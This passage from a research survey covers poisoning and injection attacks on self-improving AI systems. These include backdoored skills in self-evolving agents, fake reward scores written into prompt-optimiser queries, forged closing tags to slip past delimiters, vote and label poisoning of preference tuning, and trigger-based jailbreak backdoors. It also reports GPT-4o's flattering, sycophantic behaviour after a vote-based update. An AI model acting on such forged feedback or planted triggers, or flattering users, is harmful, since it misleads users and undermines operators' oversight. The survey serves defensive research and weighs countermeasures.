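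Hiding which language model the agent uses gave no protection. Lin and colleagues rehearsed attacks on surrogates running GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Qwen3-235B, then used them against agents running Kimi K2.5. The ASR averaged 84.6% and ranged from 59.7% to 100%. Rehearsing on Kimi K2.5 itself averaged 81.9% in the same four combinations of system and benchmark, so knowing the right model was no clear advantage. The surrogate always used the same skill-evolution system as the victim, so the results show transfer between language models but don't show whether an attack prepared for SkillOpt would work on an agent that runs Trace2Skill.

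Honest scoring failed to stop these attacks for the same reason it failed in the prompt optimiser. The spreadsheet benchmark compares certain cells with a reference workbook, so an unauthorised entry on another sheet does not lower the score. The question-answering benchmarks check only the final answer. SkillOpt also rejects changes that lower accuracy on a separate set of tasks, but a rule that is inactive without its trigger can pass that test.

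### Experience that teaches the wrong lesson

An attacker can also do damage without a trigger. *OEP* (short for obsessive experience poisoning; Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that reflect on past conversations and store general lessons in a memory shared between sessions. The attacker submits cases built around a method that works in unusual circumstances but fails on most ordinary tasks, and warns that doing anything else would have terrible consequences. Each case is designed to be accurate for the circumstances it describes, and the harm comes when the agent turns it into a rule for all tasks.

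In one example, the cases described trips that ended in disaster because nobody had checked the weather. The agent concluded that it must check the forecast before booking any travel, and later did so for an indoor business meeting. The main harm here is wasted money. In a medical example, the agent learned to prefer the diagnosis with the worst possible consequences, and chose dengue fever for a patient who had chikungunya. These are availability attacks, as defined in the previous section, because they make the agent worse for all its users.

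Ten such cases reduced a GPT-4o agent's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 91.4% to 40.3%, and on medical exam questions from 87.1% to 42.9%. On tasks that required outside tools, the average number of steps rose from 1.2 to 2.9. The ASR, which here measures how often the agent applied the bad rule, was 59.1% in mathematics, 52.0% in medicine and 71.9% in tool use.

The warning accounts for most of the attack's success. Wang and colleagues removed parts of the cases and found that the mathematics problems alone gave an ASR of 8.9%. Adding the solutions raised it to 14.6%, and adding the consequences raised it to 59.1%. A correct but atypical solution is therefore a weak attack by itself. The published travel examples instead give the normal booking procedure as the solution and then report that it led to a catastrophe, so they are closer to false reports of an outcome than to correct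 experiences.

The attacker's cases must also make up a large share of the batch the agent reflects on. The attack had little effect when most of the batch was ordinary cases, and it was strongest when the attacker's cases filled the batch. This reduces the threat to a busy service, because the shared memory that would spread a bad rule to other users also collects their honest cases.

More capable models were not reliably safer in any of these studies. The attack success rate (ASR) for mathematics was 30.6% with GPT-4o mini and 59.1% with the stronger GPT-4o. Luo and colleagues measured an ASR of about 70% with GPT-5.5 in both skill systems, well above their results with Qwen3-VL-235B. With GPT-5.4, the ASR was 46.7% in one system and 70.6% in the other.

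### Whether these attackers control only the queries

"Query only" covers attackers with quite different access. The table compares them.

| Attack | What the attacker submits | Who sets the correct answer | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries (Zhao and colleagues) | Harmful requests | Nobody, a reward model scores replies | Nothing beyond ordinary use |
| Fixed recipe (Luo and colleagues) | Tasks with invented examples and verdicts | The benchmark | The agent's replies |
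| BadEvolve, extra action (Lin and colleagues) | Tasks with an added instruction | The attacker, truthfully | The evolution method and the clean tasks |
| BadEvolve, wrong answers (Lin and colleagues) | Tasks with an added instruction | The attacker, falsely | The evolution method and the clean tasks |
| OEP (Wang and colleagues) | Cases with a solution and a warning | Nobody during the attack | Nothing beyond ordinary use |

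BadEvolve assumes an attacker who knows much more than an ordinary user. The attacker has the clean evolution tasks and a separate set of tasks for rehearsal, and understands how the skills evolve. Lin and colleagues argue that this is realistic because many such systems are open source and tasks may come from public collections. An attacker would be weaker against a company that wrote its own evolver and kept its tasks private, but nobody has measured how much weaker.

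The attacker also supplies the reference answer for each poisoned task. If the aim is to make the agent take an extra action, the reference answer is true and the grading stays accurate. If the aim is to make the agent give wrong answers, the reference answer is false, so the checker marks the wrong answer as a success and the evolver treats the step that produced it as correct. The attacker therefore decides the grades for 20 of the 60 tasks, which amounts to partial control of the scores, as in the previous section's case of a person who submits a task with its answer key.

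For this variant, Lin and colleagues report the share of tasks that the agent answers correctly without the trigger and wrongly with it, so ordinary mistakes don't inflate the result. On table questions in a system called A-Evolve, the rate was 80.0% with Kimi K2.5 and 54.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Trace2Skill, it was 34.0% with Kimi K2.5. They report no version with honest answer keys, so we can't tell from these figures how much an attacker could achieve by controlling only the wording of the tasks. An honest key would work against the attack, because the checker would mark every corrupted answer as a failure.

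The recipe of Luo and colleagues requires the least access of the three agent attacks that deliberately plant a rule. Their attacker changes only queries, although those queries contain invented verdicts that imitate feedback. All the backdoor attacks also require somebody to put the trigger into a later task. An attacker who uses the agent can do this directly. To harm other people, the attacker has to get the trigger into something those people submit, such as a spreadsheet that a supplier sends to a company's accounts department.

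### Defences against malicious queries

Screening is the most direct defence, but it works best against queries that look malicious. In tests on mathematics problems, Wang and colleagues found that a filter for suspicious prompts reduced OEP's attack success rate only from 59.1% to 58.6%. A language model that checked both inputs and memories for errors and harmful content reduced it to 40.3%. The same check brought four older attacks below 15%, because their inputs contained explicit instructions, triggers or falsehoods.

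Testing a rule before the agent stored it was a better defence against OEP than inspecting the query. In mathematics, OEP's attack success rate fell to 37.4% when the agent first searched for a wider range of cases, and to 28.9% when several agents first debated the rule. Debate also reduced the rate in tool use, from 71.9% to 30.7%. Both methods require extra computation each time the agent learns something.

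Using models trained for safety classification did not make the agent reliably resistant. When Luo and colleagues replaced two GPT-OSS models with their "safeguard" versions, the attack's success rate fell from 53.9% to 43.3% for the smaller model but rose from 47.8% to 51.7% for the larger one. This is poor evidence about screening, because the models ran the agent and the evolver and did not filter incoming queries.

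The way BadEvolve works suggests two checks that would take less effort, although Lin and colleagues leave defences to future research. An operator could have a separate model solve each submitted task and set aside those where its answer differs from the key. This would catch many false keys, along with some honest tasks that the model gets wrong, but it would miss the variant whose keys are correct. The operator could also look for text that recurs across unrelated tasks, since BadEvolve adds the same instruction to all 20. An attacker who knew about this check could reword each copy, but the evolver might then fail to detect a single pattern. Both checks can run automatically, so the operator could use them even if privacy rules prevent staff from reading customers' requests.

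Limiting who may submit tasks, and how many, reduces the number of poisoned tasks an attacker can add. BadEvolve's 20 poisoned tasks made up 29% to 33% of the total, and its attack success rate generally rose as the number of poisoned tasks increased from 1 to 40. In a pool of 2,000 tasks, the same 20 would be 1%, a share that neither Lin and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues tested. The smallest share in either study was one poisoned task added to 40 clean ones, or about 2.4%. Luo and colleagues reported a success rate of 39.4% with 5 poisoned records in 40, or 12.5%. To reach 12.5% in a pool of 1,000 tasks, an attacker would need 125 of them, and with a limit of one task per account, 125 accounts. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the operator can stop people from opening many accounts.

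The third defence is to include safety in the score. Dai and colleagues do this by maximising the average helpfulness reward *R* while keeping the average harm cost *C*, plus a safety margin *d*, at or below zero. In practice, training maximises a combined score:

average *R* − λ × (average *C* + *d*)

The weight λ rises while the system is too harmful and falls when it is safe enough. An attacker who floods the loop with harmful requests would raise the measured harm of complying, and with it the penalty. In tests of this approach, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) found that training on separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness gave better results on both than training on a single ranking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) makes the limit stricter during training so that the finished model is more likely to pass a final safety test.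 All three works adjust a model's weights. For loops that rewrite prompts, the evidence is the contrast Zhao and colleagues found between scores, none of which included an explicit penalty for harm.

A limit on average harm can also miss an attack that uses few queries. Dai and colleagues first defined the limit for every response, then switched to an average because a per-response limit is difficult to train. Suppose a harmless reply has a cost of −1 and a harmful one a cost of +1. If 3% of queries are harmful and the system complies with all of them, the average cost is −0.94. That satisfies the limit unless the operator has set the margin *d* above 0.94. Yet 3% of queries was enough to change the winning prompt in the shop example. Applying the limit separately to risky kinds of query would avoid this dilution.

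The operator also has to decide what counts as harm. A general safety model is meant to detect harms such as violence and crime, so it would probably give a good score to an assistant that promises late refunds, checks the weather too often or adds an unexplained entry to a spreadsheet. The shop needs a score that penalises promises outside its refund policy.

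## Text in a query that poses as a score

A language model that rewrites prompts receives the queries, replies and feedback as one piece of text, so a customer can write a query that includes something that looks like a score. Zhao and colleagues call this the fake reward attack. The attacker can change only queries, but if the model treats the fake score as real, the attack has some of the same effect as controlling the feedback.

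### How a query can pass for feedback

The TextGrad template from Yuksekgonul and colleagues puts the query, the response and the feedback between separate pairs of labelled tags. It tells the optimiser to improve the prompt using the text in the feedback tags, and warns that feedback may be noisy, so the optimiser has to judge which parts are correct. The template doesn't stop a query from containing its own feedback tags. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes another optimiser that passes feedback between model calls in labelled tags, so the weakness is probably not specific to TextGrad.

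Zhao and colleagues added a made-up score, in feedback tags, to each query. Queries that were likely to draw a harmful reply got a 10, and the others got a 0. If an optimiser treats these numbers as real scores, refusals score 0 and compliance scores 10, so it writes a prompt that discourages refusals. The most harmful prompt in the run told the model to minimise refusals.

The real score is still there, and the two may conflict. As a simplified model, suppose the optimiser gives the fake score *f* a weight *w* and the real score *r* the remaining weight:

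perceived score = (1 − *w*)*r* + *wf*

The shop's judge checks replies against the refund policy and gives 8 to a refusal of a late refund and 2 to a promise of one. Suppose the attacker puts a fake 10 on queries that tend to draw promises and a fake 0 on those that tend to draw refusals. If the optimiser averages the two scores, with weight *w* on the fake one and 1 − *w* on the real one, promises appear to score 2 + 8*w* and refusals 8 − 8*w*, so promises look better once *w* passes 0.375. A language model does not calculate an average like this, but the example shows that the attack can work even if the optimiser gives the real score more weight than the fake one.

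### What the attacker has to know

The attacker needs a rough idea of which queries draw harmful replies. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is easy to learn when the system is open to customers, because anyone can submit queries and note the results. The attacker does not need to know anything about the reward model or see a real score.

The attacker also has to know or guess how the optimiser labels feedback. Zhao and colleagues leave this out of their list of required knowledge, but their fake tags used the same label as TextGrad's real ones. TextGrad's labels are public, but a company's own optimiser might use private ones. The experiments don't show how well a fake score with the wrong label would work.

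Probing matters because the attacker writes the fake score before the reply exists. If the model refuses a query marked 10, the fake score rewards the refusal. GPT-4.1 initially gave harmful replies to about 7% of the test requests, so an attacker who matched scores to that behaviour would have marked only about 7 of the 100 training queries with a 10. The fake scores also go out of date as the loop runs. Once a new prompt makes the model comply with a request marked 0, that score penalises compliance. An attacker who can keep submitting queries could probe again and correct the scores.

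### What the fake scores achieved

Zhao and colleagues used the same setup as for harmful queries.

| Score that the loop tried to raise | Queries | ΔASR without fake scores | ΔASR with fake scores | Highest ASR with fake scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | All harmful | −0.02 | +0.23 | 0.30 |
| Correctness | All harmful | +0.18 | +0.48 | 0.56 |
| Helpfulness | 10% harmful, the rest mostly benign | Not tested | +0.10 | 0.18 |

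With the helpfulness score, adding fake scores changed the outcome by 25 percentage points, or about 75 of the 300 test requests. This is the clearest evidence for the attack, because the fake scores were the only difference between the two runs.

With correctness, fake scores raised ΔASR by 30 points, to 0.48. This is close to simple addition, although Zhao and colleagues describe a strong compounding effect between a vulnerable metric and fake scores. If the fake scores had added the same 25 points as before, ΔASR would have been 0.43. The difference is about 15 test requests, and each condition was run only once.

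The result for 10% is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues compare it with the −0.02 from the run in which all queries were harmful and none had a fake score. But those harmful queries led the optimiser to write safety rules, and a mostly benign batch might not. A fair comparison would need a run with the same mixture of queries and no fake scores. They also don't make clear whether the benign queries carried fake scores of 0. If they did, the attacker would have needed to control more than 10% of the queries.

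The correctness run peaked at an ASR of 0.56, slightly above the 0.54 that Zhao and colleagues reached by replacing the real scores with a measure of harm. This does not establish that fake scores are the stronger attack, because the gap is about six test requests and ΔASR was 0.48 in both cases. Each peak is the highest of 50 readings from a single run, so a second run could reverse the order. The two runs also had different real scores, so even a reliable gap would not isolate the effect of faking a score instead of controlling it.

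Zhao and colleagues suggest that operators could detect the attack from a drop in the real score. Helpfulness averaged 0.57 during the attack and 0.61 without it. The drop almost disappeared in the other conditions. Helpfulness averaged 0.60 when 10% of queries were harmful, and correctness averaged 0.54 with fake scores and 0.55 without them. An operator would also have no attack-free run to compare with.

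### Nominal and effective access

The attack shows why a threat model should distinguish nominal access, which is what the system lets an attacker write to, from effective access, which is what the attacker can influence once the loop's components have interpreted what they wrote. A customer who adds a fake score to a query has nominal access to queries and effective access to part of the feedback.

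Writing fake scores into a query gives a customer less control than hijacking the scoring service would. The customer has to predict the reply, can attach fake scores only to their own queries, and depends on the optimiser treating those scores as real.

How much access an attacker gains from a query with text that poses as a score depends on the loop as well as the attacker. In a loop that trains weights with GRPO, the query would give no access to the scores through the update, because the update is arithmetic. In a self-evolving agent, the same query might give considerable access. The invented verdicts in Luo and colleagues' attack exploit a similar confusion between text and real scores.

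The distinction also affects which defences apply. Securing the connection to the scoring service would not stop the fake reward attack, because the attack does not alter the real scores.

### Marking where each query begins and ends

Zhao and colleagues propose a defence called highlighting. The operator's software puts each query between tags that label it as a query, so that the optimiser can recognise any score inside the tags as part of the customer's text.

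Their defence model assumes that the operator controls the format of the optimiser's input but does not inspect, filter or label queries, either to protect privacy or because there are too many. The attacker can write anything in some of the queries but cannot change the format or the real feedback.

In the run with the helpfulness score, highlighting reduced ΔASR from 0.23 to 0.07 and the highest ASR from 0.30 to 0.15. It removed about two thirds of the attack's effect, leaving a gap of 9 points, or about 27 test requests, from the run without fake scores. Average helpfulness returned to 0.61, so the defence had no visible drawback apart from the extra text. Zhao and colleagues did not test highlighting with the correctness score, where the attack did the most damage, or against an attacker who knew about the tags.

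TextGrad's published template puts the query in tags that label it as the model's input. If the experiments used that template unchanged, the attack succeeded even though these tags already marked the query, and highlighting added a second set of markers.

The defence model also assumes that a fake score stays inside the query's tags, but an attacker who knows the tags could write a closing tag in the middle of the query and place the fake score after it. To the optimiser, the score would then seem to be outside the query. The operator could prevent this with software that removes or alters anything in a query that looks like a tag, without anyone having to read the query. The operator could instead add a secret random string to the tags. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest in attacking an email assistant, used delimiters with random endings and kept them secret from the contestants.

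### What happens when attackers adapt

Highlighting belongs to an older family of defences against prompt injection called spotlighting. Keegan Hines, who also co-wrote the fake reward paper, introduced spotlighting with Microsoft colleagues in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez et al., 2024). They tested three versions: delimiters around untrusted text, a special character between all its words (datamarking), and an encoding that disguises the whole text. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, delimiters cut the attack success rate by about half, from around 60%, while datamarking cut it to about 3%. They advised against delimiters, partly because an attacker who learned the format could easily imitate it.

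Later tests support that advice. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined spotlighting with delimiters on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection in office-type tasks. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. A search program that proposed attacks, tried them against the defended system and revised the most promising ones raised the success rate above 95%. People in a public contest found 265 successful attacks on the same defence.

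On some newer models, delimiters did not help even against fixed attacks. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) found that spotlighting changed the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 43.9% for Google's Gemma-4-12B and from 11.7% to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano.

Language models seem to judge the source of a text largely by its style, which may explain why tags work poorly. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether it was treating a passage as a user's message, a tool's output or its own reasoning. In one conversation, the classifiers gave an average probability of 85% that the model was treating passages written in the style of its reasoning as its own. The figure was 83% with all the tags removed and 85% when the tags labelled everything as the user's words.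 Forged reasoning also got models to comply with harmful requests 61% of the time, but 10% when Ye and colleagues reworded the same argument in a different style.

Ye and colleagues did not study optimisers or scores. If their finding carries over, a fake critique in the style of TextGrad's own feedback could pass for feedback even inside query tags. A bare number has little style to imitate, so the fake-score attack that highlighting reduced may be weaker than one that uses a fake critique.

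Some evidence is more favourable to delimiters. *LTBD* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind the fake reward attack, trained four delimiters as numerical vectors inside the model's input, leaving the model unchanged. Attackers who typed imitations of these delimiters succeeded at most 0.48% of the time on four small open models. In a simpler version of the method, moving the four vectors from the start of the input to the boundaries cut one model's attack success rate from 23.08% to 0.48%. However, the training data included the same five patterns of forgery as the test, so the result may not hold for new ones. The operator also needs access to the model's internal representation of text, which providers of hosted models such as GPT-4.1 don't normally give.

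The success of datamarking supports highlighting less than it may appear to. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that inserting markers throughout a text worked mainly by breaking up the units in which the model reads the attacker's words. Tags at the beginning and end leave those words intact. An operator could try datamarking the queries in an optimisation loop, but nobody has reported testing it against fake scores.

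These studies mostly concern agents that carry out hidden instructions, and an attacker on a loop has a harder task. The search program in Nasr and colleagues' tests received the result of every attempt, whereas a customer of the shop has to wait for the next prompt. An attacker can reduce this disadvantage by rehearsing on a private copy of TextGrad, whose code and template are public, much as Lin and colleagues tuned poisoned tasks on a surrogate agent.

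Liao, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2026), in *CPInj*, tested an adaptive attacker in a related loop, where several participants improve a prompt with TextGrad and a server merges their versions. This attacker therefore submits prompts instead of queries. The attacker used TextGrad to refine a malicious prompt until it caused subtle errors, survived merging and looked harmless to a detector. None of four existing defences against prompt injection consistently restored normal accuracy, and in several cases the defence lowered accuracy further.

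The models' built-in resistance has improved but is incomplete. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 140 tries for an even chance of success against the most resistant model and 8 against the least resistant. Highlighting adds little overhead and is worth using, but an operator should not assume that the reduction to 0.07 would hold against an attacker who adapts.

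### Keeping the score out of the text

A more dependable defence is to pass the score from the scorer to the update as a number that no language model reads. Text in a query then cannot pose as a score, however well the attacker writes it. A system called CaMeL applies a similar principle to agents. As Dhouib and colleagues describe it, CaMeL derives a fixed sequence of actions from the user's trusted request, and software outside the model enforces the rules.

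| Loop | What uses the score | Can the score stay out of the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference tuning, training on checkable tasks | Training code | It already does |
| Prompt optimisation by trying many prompts | A program that compares averages | Yes |
| Prompt optimisation by written criticism | A language model, sometimes with a numerical check afterwards | Only for the final choice of prompt |
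| Self-evolving agents | A language model that reads task records | Partly, if a program sorts the records by outcome first |

Loops that train weights have this protection by design, but a fake score might still influence the model's answer or mislead a judge model that reads the query.

A prompt optimiser can get some of the same protection by letting a language model propose prompts while a program chooses between them. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), the system reruns the previous batch of tasks with each proposed prompt and ranks the prompts by average reward. GRPO then uses these rewards to train the model that writes the prompts. That model still reads records of the earlier tasks, so a fake score in them could influence what it proposes, but a prompt ranks higher only if it raises the real score. GEPA's numerical checks on new prompts work in a similar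 way.

Numerical selection rejects only prompts with lower real scores. In Zhao and colleagues' attack on the helpfulness score, the loop started at 0.55 and averaged 0.57, so a rule that accepted any improvement on the starting prompt could have let harmful prompts through. Comparing each prompt with several alternatives would be stricter, since the loop averaged 0.61 without the attack. For the correctness score, the averages were almost the same with and without fake scores, so selection would have offered little protection.

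Removing all the text would also remove the written criticism that lets these optimisers improve prompts from few examples. An operator who wants that efficiency has to let a language model read what customers wrote, but doesn't have to let the model decide whether to install a new prompt.

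## Partial control of feedback: votes and preference labels

An attacker with partial control of feedback supplies some of the judgements that a loop learns from, while honest people or software supply the rest. This attacker has less power than one who can replace the score, because honest judgements can counteract the false ones. Most research on this kind of access concerns preference tuning, and the attackers it covers differ in what else they control.

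| Attacker | Prompt | Response | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who votes on their own chats | Writes it | Can only steer the model towards it | Thumbs up or down |
| Annotator | Receives it, or sometimes writes it | Receives two that a model wrote | Picks the better one |
| Someone who inserts whole examples | Writes it | Writes it | Writes it |

Anyone who contributes to a public preference dataset may be able to insert whole examples.

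### A user who can only prompt and vote

A chatbot user who wants to plant a falsehood must first get the model to state it. Hilel and colleagues did this with a prompt that offers the model a true answer and a false one and asks it to choose at random. The user upvotes the false answer when it appears and downvotes the true one.

The prompt has to make the false answer possible but not certain. Take a simplified case with only two answers, where the model gives the false one with probability *p*. The user gets to upvote it in a share *p* of attempts. Each upvote changes the model in proportion to 1 − *p*, because there is little room to raise a probability that is already close to 1. The average effect of an attempt is therefore proportional to:

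*p*(1 − *p*)

This is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.01 or 0.99. The attacker therefore gains about 25 times as much per attempt when the model gives the two answers with equal probability as when it almost always gives the same one.

The attack prompt should also resemble the questions that the attacker wants to draw the false answer, so Hilel and colleagues added such a question to the end of the prompt in a second version.

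When asked to choose at random, GPT-5 gave the unwanted answer 43% of the time. Of two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B gave it 47% of the time and Zephyr-7B 68%. At Zephyr's rate, a user would need about 290 prompts to collect 200 false answers to upvote.

In their main experiments, Hilel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B with KTO on 200 poisoned examples and 1,800 from a public preference dataset. They assembled the poisoned examples themselves to imitate the logs of an attacker's chats, so the evidence that a real user could obtain such examples comes from separate tests of how often models gave the unwanted answer. For comparison, they also tested an attacker who had full access to the dataset and could pair ordinary questions directly with false answers.

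| What the attacker planted | Access | Falsehood or flaw chosen in two-option questions | Falsehood or flaw in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | Votes, random-choice prompt | From 5% to 51% | No lasting effect |
| An invented animal | Votes, prompt with the question added | From 5% to 65% | No lasting effect |
| An invented animal | Full access to the dataset | From 5% to 97% | 93% |
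| False financial news | Votes | From 34% to 81% | No lasting effect |
| Insecure code | Votes | 53% after the attack | 60% after the attack |

The two-option questions probably overstate the attack's effect on facts, because they offer the model both statements, much as the attack prompt does. When the question was open-ended, the model went back to its original answers, even with 5,000 training examples, 40% of them poisoned. The exception was a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, in which the falsehood appeared in 16% of open-ended answers. A workshop poster by Hilel and colleagues gives lower figures for large amounts of data, 11% for the animal and 8% for the news.

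An attacker with full access to the dataset made the model state the falsehood in 93% of open-ended answers, so preference tuning can teach a model a false fact. The user has difficulty doing this because the model learns to prefer the false answer when a prompt offers it, but mostly doesn't carry that preference over to prompts that don't offer it.

Insecure code did carry over to ordinary programming requests. After the attacker rewarded code that skips a standard check of a website's identity, the flaw appeared in 60% of solutions to such requests. Hilel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already knows how to do is easier than overwriting what it knows. If so, votes threaten a model's habits more than its factual knowledge.

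The attack was also much weaker with DPO. Hilel and colleagues report a rate of 11% on two-option questions, relative to the model before tuning, and 5% on open-ended ones. They describe this as comparable to KTO, but the same attack reached 65% on two-option questions with KTO. The DPO result shows that the vulnerability is not unique to KTO, but it does not establish how serious the threat is for other training methods.

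A standard test of general knowledge would not have revealed the attacks. Even when the attacker had full access to the dataset, the model's score on TinyMMLU, a short exam covering many subjects, fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

Adding honest data gave little protection either. With 100 poisoned examples about financial news and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the falsehood 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning. The ordinary examples concerned other subjects, so they contained no votes against the false headlines. The test conditions were also far from those of a popular chatbot, since about 1% of the examples were poisoned, whereas 100 votes among 10 million would be 0.001%.

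### When honest votes shift a model

User votes have helped make a deployed model worse even without an attacker. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o completed on April 25, 2025 made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Votes can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, so the votes may not have been the only cause.

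OpenAI did not catch the problem in its checks before release. Automated evaluations and a small user trial both gave good results. The company judged the trial partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so a bias in the votes would have raised both the training reward and the trial result. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users liked the new version. On the Sunday night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours.

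This episode confirms that at least one major provider has trained on user votes, as the attack by Hilel and colleagues assumes. It is little guide to how many votes an attacker would need, because these votes came from ChatGPT's ordinary users, many of whom favoured the same kind of response. An attacker would have an easier task if honest users also rewarded the behaviour the attacker wanted. If the online shop counted thumbs-up clicks, for example, honest customers would probably upvote promises of late refunds too.

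### Annotators who choose between given answers

Early experiments on preference labels tested what share of the data an attacker must corrupt. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied an annotator who tries to create a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers. The annotator writes harmful requests containing a secret trigger word, then marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. Rando and Tramèr simulated this by editing a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic and training Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

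The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poisoning, it scored the harmless answer higher in about 75% of test pairs. With 0.5% of the data poisoned (212 comparisons), this fell to 44% when the trigger was present, so the model favoured the harmful answer more often than not. With 4% poisoned, it fell to about 30%. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed about the same even with 10% poisoned, so an ordinary test would not have detected the attack.

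Corrupting the chatbot itself took about ten times as much poisoned data. The attacker had to poison roughly 5% of the comparisons for the backdoor to survive the reinforcement learning stage. The annotator no longer chooses or labels the answers in that stage, so the chatbot has to produce a harmful answer to a prompt with the trigger before the corrupted reward model can reinforce it. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the operator reuses the annotators' prompts in this stage, so poisoning more prompts gives the chatbot more chances to produce such an answer. Smaller shares were enough when training made more passes over the data or when the attacker targeted a single topic, such as murder.

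In a team as large as the one behind InstructGPT, sharing the work equally, 5% would be every label from two annotators.

Many annotators can't write prompts. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) restricts the attacker to reversing labels. The attacker aims to make the chatbot's answers longer, which costs customers more when they pay by length. The paper's method, RankPoison, finds comparisons in which people preferred the shorter answer, keeps those in which a clean reward model scores the two answers almost equally, and reverses the labels on the pairs that differ most in length.

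| | Average length (tokens) | Longer than the clean model's answer | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 63.1 | – | 7.4% |
| 5% of labels reversed at random among suitable pairs | 73.5 | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| 5% of labels reversed by RankPoison | 85.6 | 73.1% | 9.9% |

Two clean models would probably each give the longer answer about half the time, so random reversals had a small effect (57.1%) and RankPoison a substantial one (73.1%). RankPoison also damaged the model's safety less than random reversals did, which would make the attack harder to notice. In a backdoor version of the attack, the poisoned model's answers were longer than the clean model's for 70.2% of questions beginning with "How" and 54.4% of other questions.

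RankPoison requires more access than a typical annotator has. It searches the whole dataset for the best labels to reverse, whereas an annotator sees only the items assigned to them. It also needs a reward model trained on clean labels. RankPoison better represents someone who can edit a finished dataset.

In Rando and Tramèr's attack, poisoning the comparisons with the greatest difference in harmfulness worked about as well as poisoning random ones. This may be because every poisoned example contains the same trigger, which gives the reward model a clear cue.

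### Inserting whole examples

An attacker who writes both the response and the label does not need the model to produce anything. *POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 22 open models, mostly with DPO. In one attack, another language model lightly edited the preferred answer to mention a particular name or topic, such as a car company, a coffee chain or a politician. The attacker also added a short, ordinary question to the prompt as the trigger. The poisoned examples made up 3% of the dataset.

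Averaged over four such names and topics, the attack raised the rate of mentions by between 0.7 percentage points (Yi-1.5-9B) and 82 points (Qwen-1.5-14B). Larger models were generally more vulnerable in the Qwen-2.5 family but less vulnerable in the Yi-1.5 family, so size did not reliably predict resistance. The share needed for success therefore differs between models, and the 5% from earlier work is the figure for the Llama 2 models and training method that Rando and Tramèr used.

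A backdoor can also respond to triggers that the attacker never used. In another test, Fu and colleagues poisoned examples whose prompts gave the current year as 2024 or 2025 and left those for 2022 and 2023 clean. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the earlier years and 27 for 2024 and 2025. It was also low for 2026 (28) and 2027 (32), although neither year appeared in the training data. Blocking 2024 and 2025 in users' prompts would therefore leave the backdoor open to later years, so an operator who found the trigger would need to delete the examples containing it and retrain the model.

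Fu and colleagues also fitted a formula for how the rate of mentions depends on the poisoned share *s*:

log(rate) = *a* + *b* × *s*

Under this formula, each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the rate by the same factor. The formula fit most cases closely, but it can only hold for small shares of poison. For the politician's name in Llama-3-8B, it predicts a rate of 100% at a share of about 2.7%, and impossible rates above 100% for larger shares.

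### The fewest labels an attacker must reverse

Later theoretical work by Yang, Xu and Lai, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, shows what determines how many labels an attacker must reverse in a fixed dataset to push a model trained with DPO towards a chosen target. It assumes a log-linear model, which describes each answer by a fixed list of numerical features and learns only how much weight to give each feature.

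Suppose the model being trained gives the recorded choice in a comparison a probability *q*. The label then pushes the weights towards that choice with a strength of β(1 − *q*), where β is a DPO setting that controls how strongly each comparison counts. If the attacker reverses the label, it pushes the opposite way with a strength of β*q*. The total change is:

β(1 − *q*) + β*q* = β

The *q* cancels out, so reversing a given label always shifts the gradient by the same amount in the same direction, whatever the model has learned so far. The size of the shift is β times the distance between the two answers' feature vectors. Each vector has a length of at most 1, so the distance is at most 2, and one reversal can shift the gradient by at most 2β.

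Training settles where all the pushes cancel out. Let *g* be the gradient of the clean data at the attacker's target, so that its length ‖*g*‖ measures how hard the honest data pushes the model away from there. The reversed labels have to cancel *g*, which gives a minimum:

number of reversals ≥ ‖*g*‖ / (2β)

If ‖*g*‖ = 20 and β = 0.1, each reversal contributes at most 0.2, so the attacker needs at least 100 reversals. An attacker who accepts a remaining push of 2 needs at least 90.

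Changing β is unlikely to give an operator much protection. A smaller β weakens each reversal, but it also weakens the honest data's resistance, because every honest comparison contributes to *g* in proportion to β.

The minimum of 100 assumes that all the reversals push in exactly the same direction. Yang, Xu and Lai also derive a stricter test that uses μ, the greatest similarity in direction between any two reversals, on a scale from 0 to 1. No attack with *K* reversals can fully succeed if:

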